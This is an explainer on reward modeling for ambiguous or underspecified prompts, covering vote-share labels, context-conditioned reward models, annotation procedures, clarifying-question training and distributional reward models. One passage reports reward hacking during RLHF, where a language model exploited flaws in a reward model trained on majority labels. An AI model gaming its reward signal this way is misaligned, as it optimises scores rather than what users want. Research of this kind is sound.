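*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models trained on vote shares with others trained on majority labels. Training on vote shares produced smaller score gaps, as the football calculation predicts, and tended to give more accurate probabilities, as measured by the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

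A 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.236 on a benchmark of human preferences when trained with vote shares, and 0.295 when trained with majority labels. The majority-label model would have scored better by answering 50% every time. On RewardBench, whose pairs are meant to have a clear winner, majority labels did better, with a Brier score of 0.194 compared with 0.209. Extra confidence hurts the score less when most questions have an agreed answer.

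The choice of labels also affected RLHF. Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a small language model and scored the results with a separate reward model. The scores soon fell when the reward model used for training had learned from majority labels. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a language model exploits flaws in the reward model. They report no such rapid fall when the reward model had learned from vote shares.

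The study is from 2026, but it builds its reward models on Llama 3 models from 2024, as Zhang and colleagues did. Vote shares still mix differences in how raters read the prompt with differences in their taste.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) has a test closer to the football problem. In its "Ties" subset, prompts have several correct answers, and a reward model has to score every correct answer above the wrong ones. The score gap between correct and incorrect answers should also be wider than the gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring correct answers. A reward model should pass the same test when the correct answers are the two football explanations and the wrong one is about cricket. An auditor could build such a set from prompts with two known readings, but passing it would show only that the reward model scores both answers highly, not that it can identify which one a user wants.

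To test that, an auditor could add "I mean soccer" to the prompt and see whether the reward model reverses its ranking. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) ran a similar test on 24 reward models, using responses that differed in style. They generated four responses to each request, then wrote a more specific prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a short, formal response. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a long, casual one.

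The best reward model chose the right response in 69.97% of two-way comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With four responses to choose from, the highest accuracy was 49.27%, against 25% for guessing. Answers about soccer and American football differ in content as well as style, so they might be easier for a reward model to match to a prompt. Still, if raters' votes depend on what the user meant, a developer who adds the intended meaning to the prompt should check that the reward model's scores change with it.

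## Recording the intended reading with each label

A reward model can learn to follow the user's meaning only if the training data include that meaning. Pitis and colleagues propose settling the context before judging the responses. If the prompt asked for the rules of football, raters would compare two responses for a user who means soccer, or for a user who means the American game, and the reward model would receive that information along with the prompt.

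### Two sources of error

In Pitis and colleagues' intent model, described earlier, a prompt $x$ expresses only part of what the user wants, and the rater has to infer the rest. Adding a context $z$, such as "the user means soccer", narrows the possibilities. The value of a response $y$ to the bare prompt is an average over contexts, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$u(x, y) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, u\big((x, z), y\big)$$

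For a choice between two responses, only the gap between their values matters. Let $\Delta_z$ be the true gap in context $z$ and $p_z$ the true probability of that context, so the overall gap is $\Delta = \sum_z p_z \Delta_z$. The reward model's estimates, $\hat\Delta_z$ and $\hat p_z$, combine in the same way. Adding and subtracting $\sum_z p_z \hat\Delta_z$ splits the error in two:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z p_z(\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z) + \sum_z \hat\Delta_z(p_z - \hat p_z)$$

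The size of a sum never exceeds the sizes of its terms added together, which gives the bound:

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \underbrace{\sum_z p_z\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z|}_{\text{misjudging the responses}} + \underbrace{\sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p_z - \hat p_z|}_{\text{misjudging the context}}$$

Suppose 70% of the people who write a prompt want role play and 30% want practice. Response A is better than response B by 2 for role play and worse by 2 for practice. The reward model assigns each reading a probability of 0.5 and estimates the gaps as 1.5 and −1.5. The true overall gap is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, and the estimated gap is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0, so the error is 0.8. In the bound, misjudging the responses contributes 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5, and misjudging the context contributes 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The total, 1.1, is higher than the actual error because the reward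 model underestimates both A's lead for role play and B's lead for practice, and these mistakes partly cancel.

Correcting only the probabilities would reduce the error from 0.8 to 0.2, but correcting only the gaps would leave it at 0.8, because equal and opposite gaps still average to zero when weighted 50/50. Better judgements within each context are therefore not enough if the system misjudges how common each context is.

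The bound applies to a system that estimates contexts and gaps separately, which an ordinary reward model doesn't do. It also doesn't measure how hard either estimate is, which depends partly on how much the context contains. With no context, all the difficulty lies in judging the responses. If the context is something like "the preferred response is B", the judgement is trivial, but inferring that context is as hard as writing the response. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. For labelling, a useful context states what the user wants and leaves the rater to work out which response provides it.

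### Data in which the context decides the winner

Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets, which contain over 20,000 synthetic items, to test whether reward models use context. Each prompt has two responses and two contexts, and changing the context reverses which response is preferred. A reward model that doesn't use the context should therefore score about 50%.

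One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Of the two responses, one covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the pizza industry. Each context is either a criterion or a scenario. A criterion states directly what the response should do, such as "Considers the economic impact of pineapple on pizza on the food industry". A scenario describes the user's situation, such as being a high school student preparing for a business studies competition.

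The prompts came from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo chose two criteria that were different but not direct opposites, then wrote a response to suit each. It later wrote a scenario to match each criterion, and it checked its own work after both stages. About 42,000 prompts yielded 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers then judged 100 items with criteria and 100 with scenarios without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

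Most of these prompts are probably underspecified rather than ambiguous. The request for a pizza essay is clear, but the best essay depends on why the student needs it. The datasets test whether a reward model uses added information, an ability it also needs when that information settles an ambiguity.

### Do reward models use the context?

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model chose the correct response. Multifaceted Bench is another synthetic dataset, in which the context is a system prompt (a standing instruction to a chatbot).

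| Model | RPR criteria, no context | RPR criteria, with context | RPR scenarios, with context | Multifaceted Bench, no context | Multifaceted Bench, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 51.6 | 67.9 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on RPR | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 51.7 | 78.7 |
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 | 50.2 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 50.6 | 68.7 |
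| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 50.1 | 64.0 |

Every model used the context, and the models without RPR training did better with explicit criteria than with scenarios. The fine-tuned model's scores on RPR overstate its ability, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training and test items in the same way. Its gain of about 11 points on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence that the training carries over to other data. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

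Reward models can also give context too little weight. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to give poor responses higher ratings, then tested the models on human choices from Chatbot Arena. The original Mistral model agreed with the human choice 64.8% of the time, down from 77.6% without the instruction. The fine-tuned version's agreement fell from 77.2% to 51.8%, but fully following the instruction would have lowered it to about 23%.

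The choice of training items mattered more than their number. When the researchers fine-tuned the Mistral model on 40,000 items from a dataset in which context rarely changes the winner, its score on Multifaceted Bench dropped from 67.9% to 64.1%. Fine-tuning on a mixture of about 34,000 items instead raised the score to 78.7%. Roughly 20,000 of those items came from RPR, and the rest were ordinary comparisons with generic contexts such as "N/A". A developer who records readings should therefore include many training items whose context affects the label.

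### Inferring the context from existing labels

Developers often can't go back and ask raters what they thought a prompt meant. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) try to recover the missing contexts from ordinary choices. Their reward model has several "heads", each of which scores a response separately, and a router that weights the heads according to the prompt. Training adjusts the heads and the router together to predict the recorded choices, without context labels.

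A second stage uses a small set of comparisons that do include context. Suppose two heads start with equal weight, and one assigns the recorded choice a probability of 0.9 while the other assigns it 0.1. In the simplest update, the new weights are proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, which makes them 90% and 10%. The router then learns to predict such weights from the prompt and context, so it can choose suitable heads for a new user.

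With 50 context-labelled examples for each of nine attributes, *MiCRo* scored 82.2% on RPR, compared with 65.9% for a single-score reward model. The gain was smaller on HelpSteer2, which has five attributes, from 76.3% to 78.3%. The gain on RPR was large partly because Shen and colleagues removed training pairs on which all the attributes favoured the same response, so the single-score model had to fit many conflicting labels. When they trained both models on a much larger general dataset, the single-score model reached 80.0% on RPR and *MiCRo* reached 81.1%.

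This method suits contexts that recur across prompts, such as a preference for simple explanations, better than one-off ambiguities. Knowing that a rater took "football" to mean soccer doesn't help predict whether they took "transformer" to mean an electrical device. *MiCRo*'s heads might capture a rater's country or expertise, but they are unlikely to learn the two readings of a prompt that appears once.

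Inferring a user profile from past choices has the same limitation. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label RPR items for five invented users. Their fine-tuned model matched 52.8% of these labels with no profile and 63.7% with a profile that GPT-4 inferred from two choices. With a profile inferred from 32 choices, the model matched 76.2%, close to the 80.3% it matched with the real profile.

There are reasons for caution about learning context from examples. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that infers a criterion from example comparisons and assumes that all the examples share it. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the examples they gave to personalised reward models. This seldom changed the models' predictions, although the examples did improve accuracy in training.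 The models apparently learned something from the examples without relying much on which response the user had preferred. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that small models adapted poorly to unfamiliar preferences when given only two-way choices, and did better when also given the time each choice took.

### A procedure for recording readings

A developer who is still collecting data can record the reading directly. The procedure below draws on these results, but nobody has tested it as a whole:

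1. If the prompt's author is available, ask them to complete the sentence "I am asking because ..." before they see any responses. Use their answer as the reading and go to step 5.
2. Otherwise, show the bare prompt to five readers who won't rate the responses. Each writes one sentence about what the user probably wants, and adds any other reading that seems possible.
3. Group sentences that mean the same thing. Ask the five readers which of the resulting readings a real user could plausibly have in mind, and keep those that at least three accept.
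4. Have two raters compare the responses under each reading. If the same response wins every time, store one item without a reading. If the winner changes, or the two raters disagree, store a separate item for each reading.
5. Show each rater the prompt with one reading and ask which response is better and by how much. Include the option "neither response fits this reading".
6. Store the reading with the label, along with who supplied it and how many readers thought of it unprompted.

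For the football prompt, three readers might write that the user wants the American game and two that the user wants soccer. The dataset would then contain two items with the same prompt and responses but opposite labels. The labels wouldn't conflict, because the reading is part of the reward model's input.

Step 4 keeps the number of items manageable. Malaviya and colleagues found an average of about nine important follow-up questions per query. With three possible answers to each of nine questions, a single query would have 19,683 possible contexts. Most of them wouldn't change which of two particular responses is better, so there is no need to store them.

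The readers in step 3 decide by majority which readings are plausible. Requiring unanimity would remove many of the prompts that the procedure is meant to keep. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark that tests when a chatbot should apply a user's stored preferences, kept only the cases on which three annotators agreed. This suits a benchmark that needs clear answers, but the excluded cases include preferences that people interpret differently.

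Five readers can easily miss a less common reading. If 40% of people would think of a reading first, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the five does, but if only 10% would, the chance is 41%. A language model can suggest more readings for the readers to vote on, but its list will also have gaps. In Malaviya and colleagues' study, human checkers judged about 75% of the model-written answer sets to be complete. The same study found signs that GPT-4o's default responses suit Western and higher-income users best, although human and model ratings of this agreed only weakly to moderately. Readers should therefore come from the places where people will use the chatbot.

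The wording of a reading may also affect the reward model. Zhou and Li gave reward models three paraphrases of each request and checked whether the ranking of four responses stayed the same. The model with the highest pairwise accuracy gave identical rankings only 57.95% of the time. Training on two or three wordings of each reading might make the rankings more consistent, and testing on several would show whether they still change with the wording.

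### What the procedure costs

Malaviya and colleagues paid $1.75 per judgement, based on seven minutes at $15 an hour. At that price, having three raters judge each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs under a single reading would cost about $55,000.

Starting with the pairs on which raters have already disagreed is cheaper. MultiPref has about 4,080 diverging pairs, and Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that ambiguity contributes to roughly 800 of them. If two coders spend two minutes each on every diverging pair, finding those 800 costs about $4,100. Having five readers spend a minute on each of the 800 prompts adds $1,000, and having three raters judge each pair under two readings adds $8,400. The total is about $13,500, excluding platform fees and management, and specialist raters would cost more. This approach also misses ambiguous prompts on which the original raters happened to agree.

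### Raters may invent the context

People can explain choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot responses and justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page showed the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps. One person who had chosen an answer about Venus then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it was wrong. The page didn't show the two responses side by side, which made the swaps harder to notice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. The experiment didn't ask how people had read the prompt, but it is a good reason not to rely on explanations people give after choosing.

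Language models can also write a convincing context for either response. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe a user who would prefer a given response, including responses that people had rejected. A GPT-4o judge found that 91% of the best model's descriptions led to the intended response. Many descriptions can also fit the same choice. Someone who asks "What should I eat tonight?" might prefer "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" because they like vegetarian food, enthusiasm or brevity. A plausible context is therefore weak evidence of what a rater was thinking.

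Pitis and colleagues' results on 1,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena show how much the timing can matter. Their fine-tuned model agreed with 77.2% of the choices without context. Agreement rose only to 78.1% when GPT-4 wrote a context without knowing which response the person had chosen, but to 90.9% when GPT-4 knew the choice. Knowing the choice may have helped GPT-4 identify what the person really wanted, or the context may have just revealed the choice. These figures don't show which happened, so an evaluation should never use contexts written by someone who knows the label.

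Raters therefore state their reading of the prompt before they see the responses, so that it is fixed before the comparison. In the repeat-rating design described earlier, they state it after choosing, because the aim there is to discover what they assume when nobody has asked them for a reading.

A label can be correct even if the annotator invented the reading behind it. "If the user means soccer, the soccer response is better" is true even if the user meant American football. But invented readings distort the estimate of how common each reading is. The best protection against this is a statement from the prompt's author of what they meant.

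### Model-written contexts may be too easy

GPT-4 Turbo wrote each RPR response to satisfy a criterion, then used the same criterion as the context. Real responses rarely fit a user's needs so closely. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that they accepted rather easy judgements to avoid invalid items. The scenarios were meant to be less direct, but in the one for the nutrition essay, the student wants "credible nutritional information and historical context", which nearly repeats the criterion.

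Real users may mention their purpose briefly, several messages earlier, or not at all. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.1% on criteria but 74.8% on scenarios, which suggests that less direct contexts are harder to use. Shen and colleagues list explicit and partly synthetic contexts as a limitation of *MiCRo*. Zhou and Li leave open whether their rankings of reward models would hold for requests written by people.

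A developer can check this with a test set of real prompts whose writers have stated their purpose in their own words. The responses should come from the chatbot as it normally runs, without access to the stated purpose. If a reward model does well on RPR but improves little when given these statements, its training contexts were probably too easy.

### The deployed model still has to guess

A user who types "Explain the rules of football" doesn't say which reading they intend. Sometimes the system can infer it from the conversation, the user's location or a system prompt. When it can't, the part of the bound that comes from misjudging the context remains. In the worked example, the error is 0.5 if the system correctly assumes that the user wants role play, but 3.5 if it assumes practice, because it estimates a gap of −1.5 when the true gap is 2.

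Recorded readings still help here, because the developer can score each response under each reading and average the scores. In the football example, the combined response (worth 0.8 to everyone) has the highest average, although it came second in the Borda ranking. Choices alone don't show how much better one response is than another, so in step 5 annotators also give the strength of each preference. Separate scores for each response would be better still.

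The developer also needs to know how common each reading is among users. If three of five readers choose the American game, the 95% confidence interval for its share runs from about 23% to 88%, even if the readers are typical of users. Five readers are too few to estimate the shares reliably, though they can list the main readings. On a US sports app, perhaps 90% of users mean the American game, which makes the American response worth 0.9 and the combined response a slightly worse choice. Asking a random sample of the app's users what they meant would give a better estimate than any panel of raters.

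## Judging clarifying questions by how the conversation ends

When a chatbot can't tell which kind of football a user means, it could ask. In May 2024, Zhang, Knox and Choi asked three chatbots who the highest-paid football player is (*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, 2024). GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet named soccer players, Gemini named an American football quarterback, and none of them asked which game the user meant. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues found similar behavior in two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which usually tried to answer ambiguous requests straight away when the ambiguity wasn't pointed out (*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, 2026).

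Zhang, Knox and Choi speculate that models learn this habit from the way developers collect preferences. If one reply names a soccer player and the other asks "Soccer or American football?", a rater who sees only these replies has to compare a finished answer with a question that hasn't yet led to one. A rater who had soccer in mind has an obvious reason to pick the finished answer, and one who notices that the prompt is unclear still has to imagine how the chatbot would respond once the user answered its question.

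Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, offer a similar explanation for their results from ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the models had to classify questions, most recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. But most also called many clear questions ambiguous, so those figures overstate how well they recognised ambiguity. When the models had to answer the same questions, none asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time. Neither paper tests the explanation on human raters. Researchers could test it by having the same people judge the same pairs twice, once from the next reply alone and once after seeing what followed the clarifying question.

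### Letting the rater answer the question

The second kind of judgement is what Zhang, Knox and Choi propose, under the name of double-turn preferences. Each rater replies to the clarifying question according to their own reading of the prompt. The model uses that reply to write an answer, and only then does the rater judge whether the conversation produced what they wanted. A direct answer gets the same check without the extra turn. With $k$ raters, the score of a candidate reply $r$ is

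$$S(r) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

where $y_i$ is the answer that rater $i$ wanted, $\hat y_i$ is the answer they got, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The higher-scoring reply becomes the preferred one. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, to discourage needless questions.

Suppose two raters take "football" to mean soccer and a third takes it to mean the American game.

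| Rater's reading | Direct answer about soccer | After "Soccer or American football?" | After "Do you want a name or a salary?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | Right | Right | Right |
| Soccer | Right | Right | Right |
| American football | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Score | 2/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |

In an ordinary vote on the next reply, the direct answer might well win two to one. Under double-turn labelling, it loses to the first question but still beats the second, which does equally well but takes an extra turn.

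The developer has to add up the outcomes before breaking any ties. Both soccer raters got what they wanted either way, so neither has a reason to prefer the question. If the developer broke those two ties first, the direct answer would win by two votes to one.

The label also depends on how well the model can use the reply. If the model knew nothing about American football salaries and named the wrong quarterback, the first question would score 2/3 and lose to the direct answer. That would be sensible, because asking wouldn't have helped anybody, but the label would go out of date once the model improved.

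### The experiment with simulated users

Zhang, Knox and Choi tested the method on factual questions from Google searches, with simulated users in place of human raters. Annotators had already supplied one or more correct answers to each question, and the researchers simulated one user for each distinct answer, who wanted that answer. Of the 1,960 test questions, 1,172 are ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each.

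The researchers first trained small language models to ask questions, using examples written by GPT-4. Each model then produced six candidate questions per prompt, a simulator replied as each user, and a separate model gave the final answers. The researchers ranked the candidates by outcome and used the ranked pairs for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. For comparison, they also ranked the same kind of candidates with Starling, an ordinary reward model that was not given the outcomes.

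The table gives answer F1 on the full test set. Answer F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the answers users received match the ones they expected.

| System | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Gemma (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, Starling ranked the questions | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
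| Always asks, outcomes ranked the questions | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, before preference training | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Outcome labels beat Starling's by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Starling's rankings hardly helped Llama 3 or Gemma, which suggests that a reward model can't easily tell a useful question from a merely plausible one. When the researchers sampled as many direct answers as the annotators had supplied, the scores barely changed, so direct answering didn't score badly just because it gave one answer where several were correct.

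These results don't test the original hypothesis, though. Starling compared questions only with other questions, so its rankings can't show whether it would favour direct answers. Starling also learned from AI feedback, so neither side of the comparison involved human raters.

A more serious problem is that, on average, asking helped at least as much when there was nothing to clarify. Outcome-trained models outscored models that answered directly by 11 to 13 points on the ambiguous questions and by 12 to 15 points on the unambiguous ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi consider this a further benefit, since a question can help a model recover an answer it would otherwise miss. But the simulated user knows the expected answer and can hint at it.

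In one of the GPT-4 examples, the prompt is "who won the red army or the white army", and the clarifying question is whether the user means the Russian Civil War or a specific battle. The user who expects "the white army" replies "Specific battle". The evaluation discards replies that contain the answer, but this one would pass even though it reveals which army to name. Someone who wanted to find out who won couldn't give that hint. Annotators may have missed second readings of some questions labelled unambiguous, but this seems unlikely to explain gains of that size.

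### Learning when to ask

A chatbot that always asks would be tiresome, so Zhang, Knox and Choi also trained models to choose between asking and answering directly. They added a direct answer to the six candidate questions and ranked all seven options by outcome. These models asked on 56% to 61% of the test questions and gained 3 to 4 points over always answering directly, a much smaller gain than that of the models that always asked.

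The models didn't choose very well which prompts to ask about. Llama 2 scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the researchers picked the prompts at random and kept the share of questions the same. For Gemma, the figures were 24.6 and 23.6. A developer could probably do better by sending a random 56% to 61% of prompts to the model that always asks and the rest to the one that never does. Averaging their scores gives about 28 for Llama 2, 31 for Llama 3 and 29 for Gemma.

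The models' decisions about whether to ask matched human labels of ambiguity only about 54% of the time. Always asking would have matched the labels more often, since 60% of the test questions are ambiguous.

The training labels may explain this result. Only about 10% of the questions in the training set have more than one distinct answer. Each of the rest has a single simulated user, so a clarifying question can beat a direct answer only if the user's reply helps the model get right what it would otherwise get wrong. A model trained on such labels learns to ask when it is likely to be wrong, whether or not the prompt is ambiguous. The models partly learned this, as they were 4 to 7 percentage points better than random choice at identifying the clear questions they could answer correctly without help.

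### LLM judges prefer answers to questions

*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, provides evidence that evaluators mark down clarifying questions. The study used responses to underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that a chatbot shouldn't simply carry out. GPT-4o sorted the responses by type, and an LLM judge scored each one out of 10. Responses that asked for clarification averaged 6.94, compared with 8.48 for those that covered several readings.

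They also examined the 50 prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, that their distributional reward model rated most divisive. Eight were underspecified. For six of those eight, one of the models asked for clarification, and in five of the six cases the judge scored that reply below the competing one.

Five losses in six is weak evidence. A judge that tossed a coin would produce at least five losses in six 11% of the time. The replies also differed in ways other than whether they asked a question. In one case, a user wanted three Spanish translations of an obscure and rather crude English phrase. Gemini 1.5 warned the user that the phrase was suggestive and might offend, then asked what it meant, and scored 2. GPT-4 Turbo offered translations and scored 8. The warning alone could have lowered Gemini's score.

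The larger gap, on CocoNot, is between clarifying questions and answers that cover several readings. Such answers may deserve the higher score because they save the user a turn, so the gap doesn't show that a judge would prefer an answer covering only one reading over a clarifying question. All of these scores come from language models, which may have picked up the bias from human preferences or from somewhere else.

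### People may be too generous afterwards

Human raters could err in the opposite direction once they have answered a question. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before responding. This group was more satisfied and felt better understood, but spent less time reviewing each response (an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 in the other group) and accepted more responses unchanged (60%, compared with 46%).

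Two of every three responses broke one of the user's stated requirements, for example by scheduling installation in two weeks when the user needed it within one. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty responses, and people who hadn't accepted 39%. Some of that difference is legitimate, because the assistant followed the preferences people gave it and picked at random for people it hadn't asked, so the first group got responses that suited them better in other respects. Yet within the first group, people accepted 60% of the faulty responses when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else.

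Double-turn labels from human raters could therefore reward a question for making people feel understood. Exact matching against a known answer avoids this, but few chatbot requests have a known answer. A developer could instead have raters list what a good answer must contain before they see any reply. Someone else, who took no part in the conversation, would then check the final answer against that list.

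### Labels that say more than which reply won

A double-turn label records which reply did better, but not by how much or why. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, score each question by how much the user's reply raises the log-probability of the correct answer:

$$\text{gain} = \ln P(y^* \mid \text{conversation with the reply}) - \ln P(y^* \mid \text{conversation without it})$$

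Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, and the probabilities come from a language model that stays fixed during training. If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the question earns ln 4, or about 1.39, and if the reply leaves the probability unchanged, the question earns 0.

In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers two years. When one model asked "Could you provide more context?", the user restated the request and the model answered wrongly. A model trained with this score asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure.

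The gain rewards good questions, but it can't teach a model to ask if the model never asks any. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus for asking when the prompt is labeled "ambiguous", and a penalty for asking about a clear prompt or failing to ask about an ambiguous one. On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, their 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on about 87% of ambiguous prompts, compared with only 17% without the bonus and penalty. Rewarding outcomes alone evidently doesn't replace labeling which prompts are ambiguous.

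Even with the penalty, the model asked clarifying questions on 26% of clear prompts. Only 16% of PACIFIC's prompts are ambiguous, so if the test set has the same mix, about 61% of the model's questions were unnecessary.

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) reward the content of a question as well as the final answer. They delete details from a complete problem, list what they removed, and reward questions about those details. The penalty for answering too early is twice the penalty for a wrong final answer. Accuracy on incomplete problems rose from 33% to 62%, but the share of clear tasks that the model handled without asking fell from 100% to 62.5%. Every score reported for the clear tasks is a multiple of one eighth, so there may have been only eight of them. Still, one would expect such a fall if training consists of prompts that need a question or a correction.

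### What another turn costs

The tie-break in double-turn labelling gives almost no weight to the user's time, since a clarifying question that satisfies 100 out of 100 raters beats a direct answer that satisfies 99. But with only three raters, the labels can miss a reading. If 10% of users mean soccer, a panel of three has a 27% chance of including at least one of them, and on most other panels the direct answer wins the tie.

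An explicit penalty for asking is easier to reason about. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and having to reply to a question subtracts $c$, so that asking is worth $1 - c$. When 60% of users mean the American game, the best alternative is the earlier response that covers both games, which is worth 0.8 to everyone, so asking is better only if $c$ is below 0.2. On a US sports app where 90% mean the American game, the best alternative is the direct answer, which is worth 0.9, so $c$ has to be below 0.1.

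*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores whole conversations in a similar way. The assistant gets 1 point for identifying what the user meant, and loses points for every token it writes, for questions that don't help, and for questions it asks after the meaning is clear. The benchmark treats all readings as equally likely, so a developer who uses the formula should weight the readings by how common they are.

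Double-turn labelling also lets the user reply to a clarifying question but not to a direct answer, even though a user who gets an answer about the wrong kind of football could correct it. Dutta and colleagues allow for such corrections by using a simulated user who corrects wrong assumptions as well as answering questions. They count the wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions in each conversation.

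On ambiguous factual questions, GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation without special instructions. Telling it to clarify cut that to 0.28, but lengthened the average conversation from 1.90 turns to 4.20 and led to 1.83 repeated questions per conversation. Final accuracy fell slightly, from 63% to 60%. The researchers then used the three counts to refine the instructions, and the model averaged 0.68 wrong assumptions and 2.10 turns. Raters could mark the same three faults to show developers whether a conversation failed because the model guessed or because it asked too many questions.

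Dutta and colleagues' simulated user notices every wrong assumption, but real users miss some. Someone who asks for the year of Malaysia's independence and receives only 1957 may never learn that they needed 1963. Guessing first is therefore risky unless the user can recognise a wrong guess.

### How far to trust a simulated user

If three human raters each replied to six candidate questions, they would hold 18 short conversations for every prompt. Simulating the user avoids this work, but the choice of simulator can affect the result. Dutta and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with a language model told to play the user. GPT-5.4's measured accuracy was 63% when GPT-5 played the user and 45% when the much smaller Phi-4 did. When the simulator could reveal only items from a fixed list of the user's preferences, accuracy was 62% with either model.

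That makes the labels more reproducible, but it doesn't make them reflect real users any better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user cooperates and answers accurately, whereas a real user might ignore the question, misunderstand it or give up.

A developer who has already recorded readings, as in the previous section's procedure, can at least keep the simulated user from hinting at the expected answer by giving it the reading ("I mean soccer") instead of the answer. Human raters could then hold the same conversations for a few hundred prompts, and the developer could check how often the raters and the simulated user prefer the same reply.

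## Predicting disputed prompts, then filtering or down-weighting them

Stated readings and double-turn labels both take extra work from people. A developer with an existing dataset often has only one label per pair, and so can't tell which pairs a larger panel would have disagreed on. One option is to train a model to predict disagreement, then remove the pairs likely to be disputed or give them less weight.

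### Giving each response a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. In the version that Zhang and colleagues built, the score of response A follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$. The mean is how good raters find the response on average, and the standard deviation is how much they differ about it. The difference between two responses' scores then has its own normal distribution:

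$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

A rater who likes one of two similar responses will usually like the other, and the correlation $\rho$ accounts for this. In training, $\rho$ is the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant.

Fixed cut-offs turn the difference into an answer. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything higher is a significant preference for A. The cut-offs for B are the same but negative.

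Suppose the model gives the American football response a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and the soccer response a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.6. If we ignore the correlation, the difference has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2. For two similar explanations of soccer with the same means but standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5.

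| Pair | A significantly | A slightly | Tie | B slightly | B significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American football (A) and soccer (B) | 31% | 19% | 19% | 15% | 16% |
| Two explanations of soccer | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% | 0% |

A single-score reward model that gives both pairs a score gap of 0.5 would treat them alike. The distributional model predicts that annotators will be divided over one pair and mildly indifferent about the other.

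Training pushes the predicted percentages towards the answers that raters gave. It requires every rater's label, because a majority vote could record "A wins" for both pairs and erase the difference between them. Once trained, the model needs only the text, so a developer can train it on a dataset like MultiPref and run it on one with a single label per pair.

Zhang and colleagues rank pairs by how likely they are to divide people, using the score $|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$, with $\lambda$ tuned on 500 other examples. Low scores suggest a dispute. With $\lambda = 1$, the football pair scores −2.3 and the two soccer explanations score −0.2.

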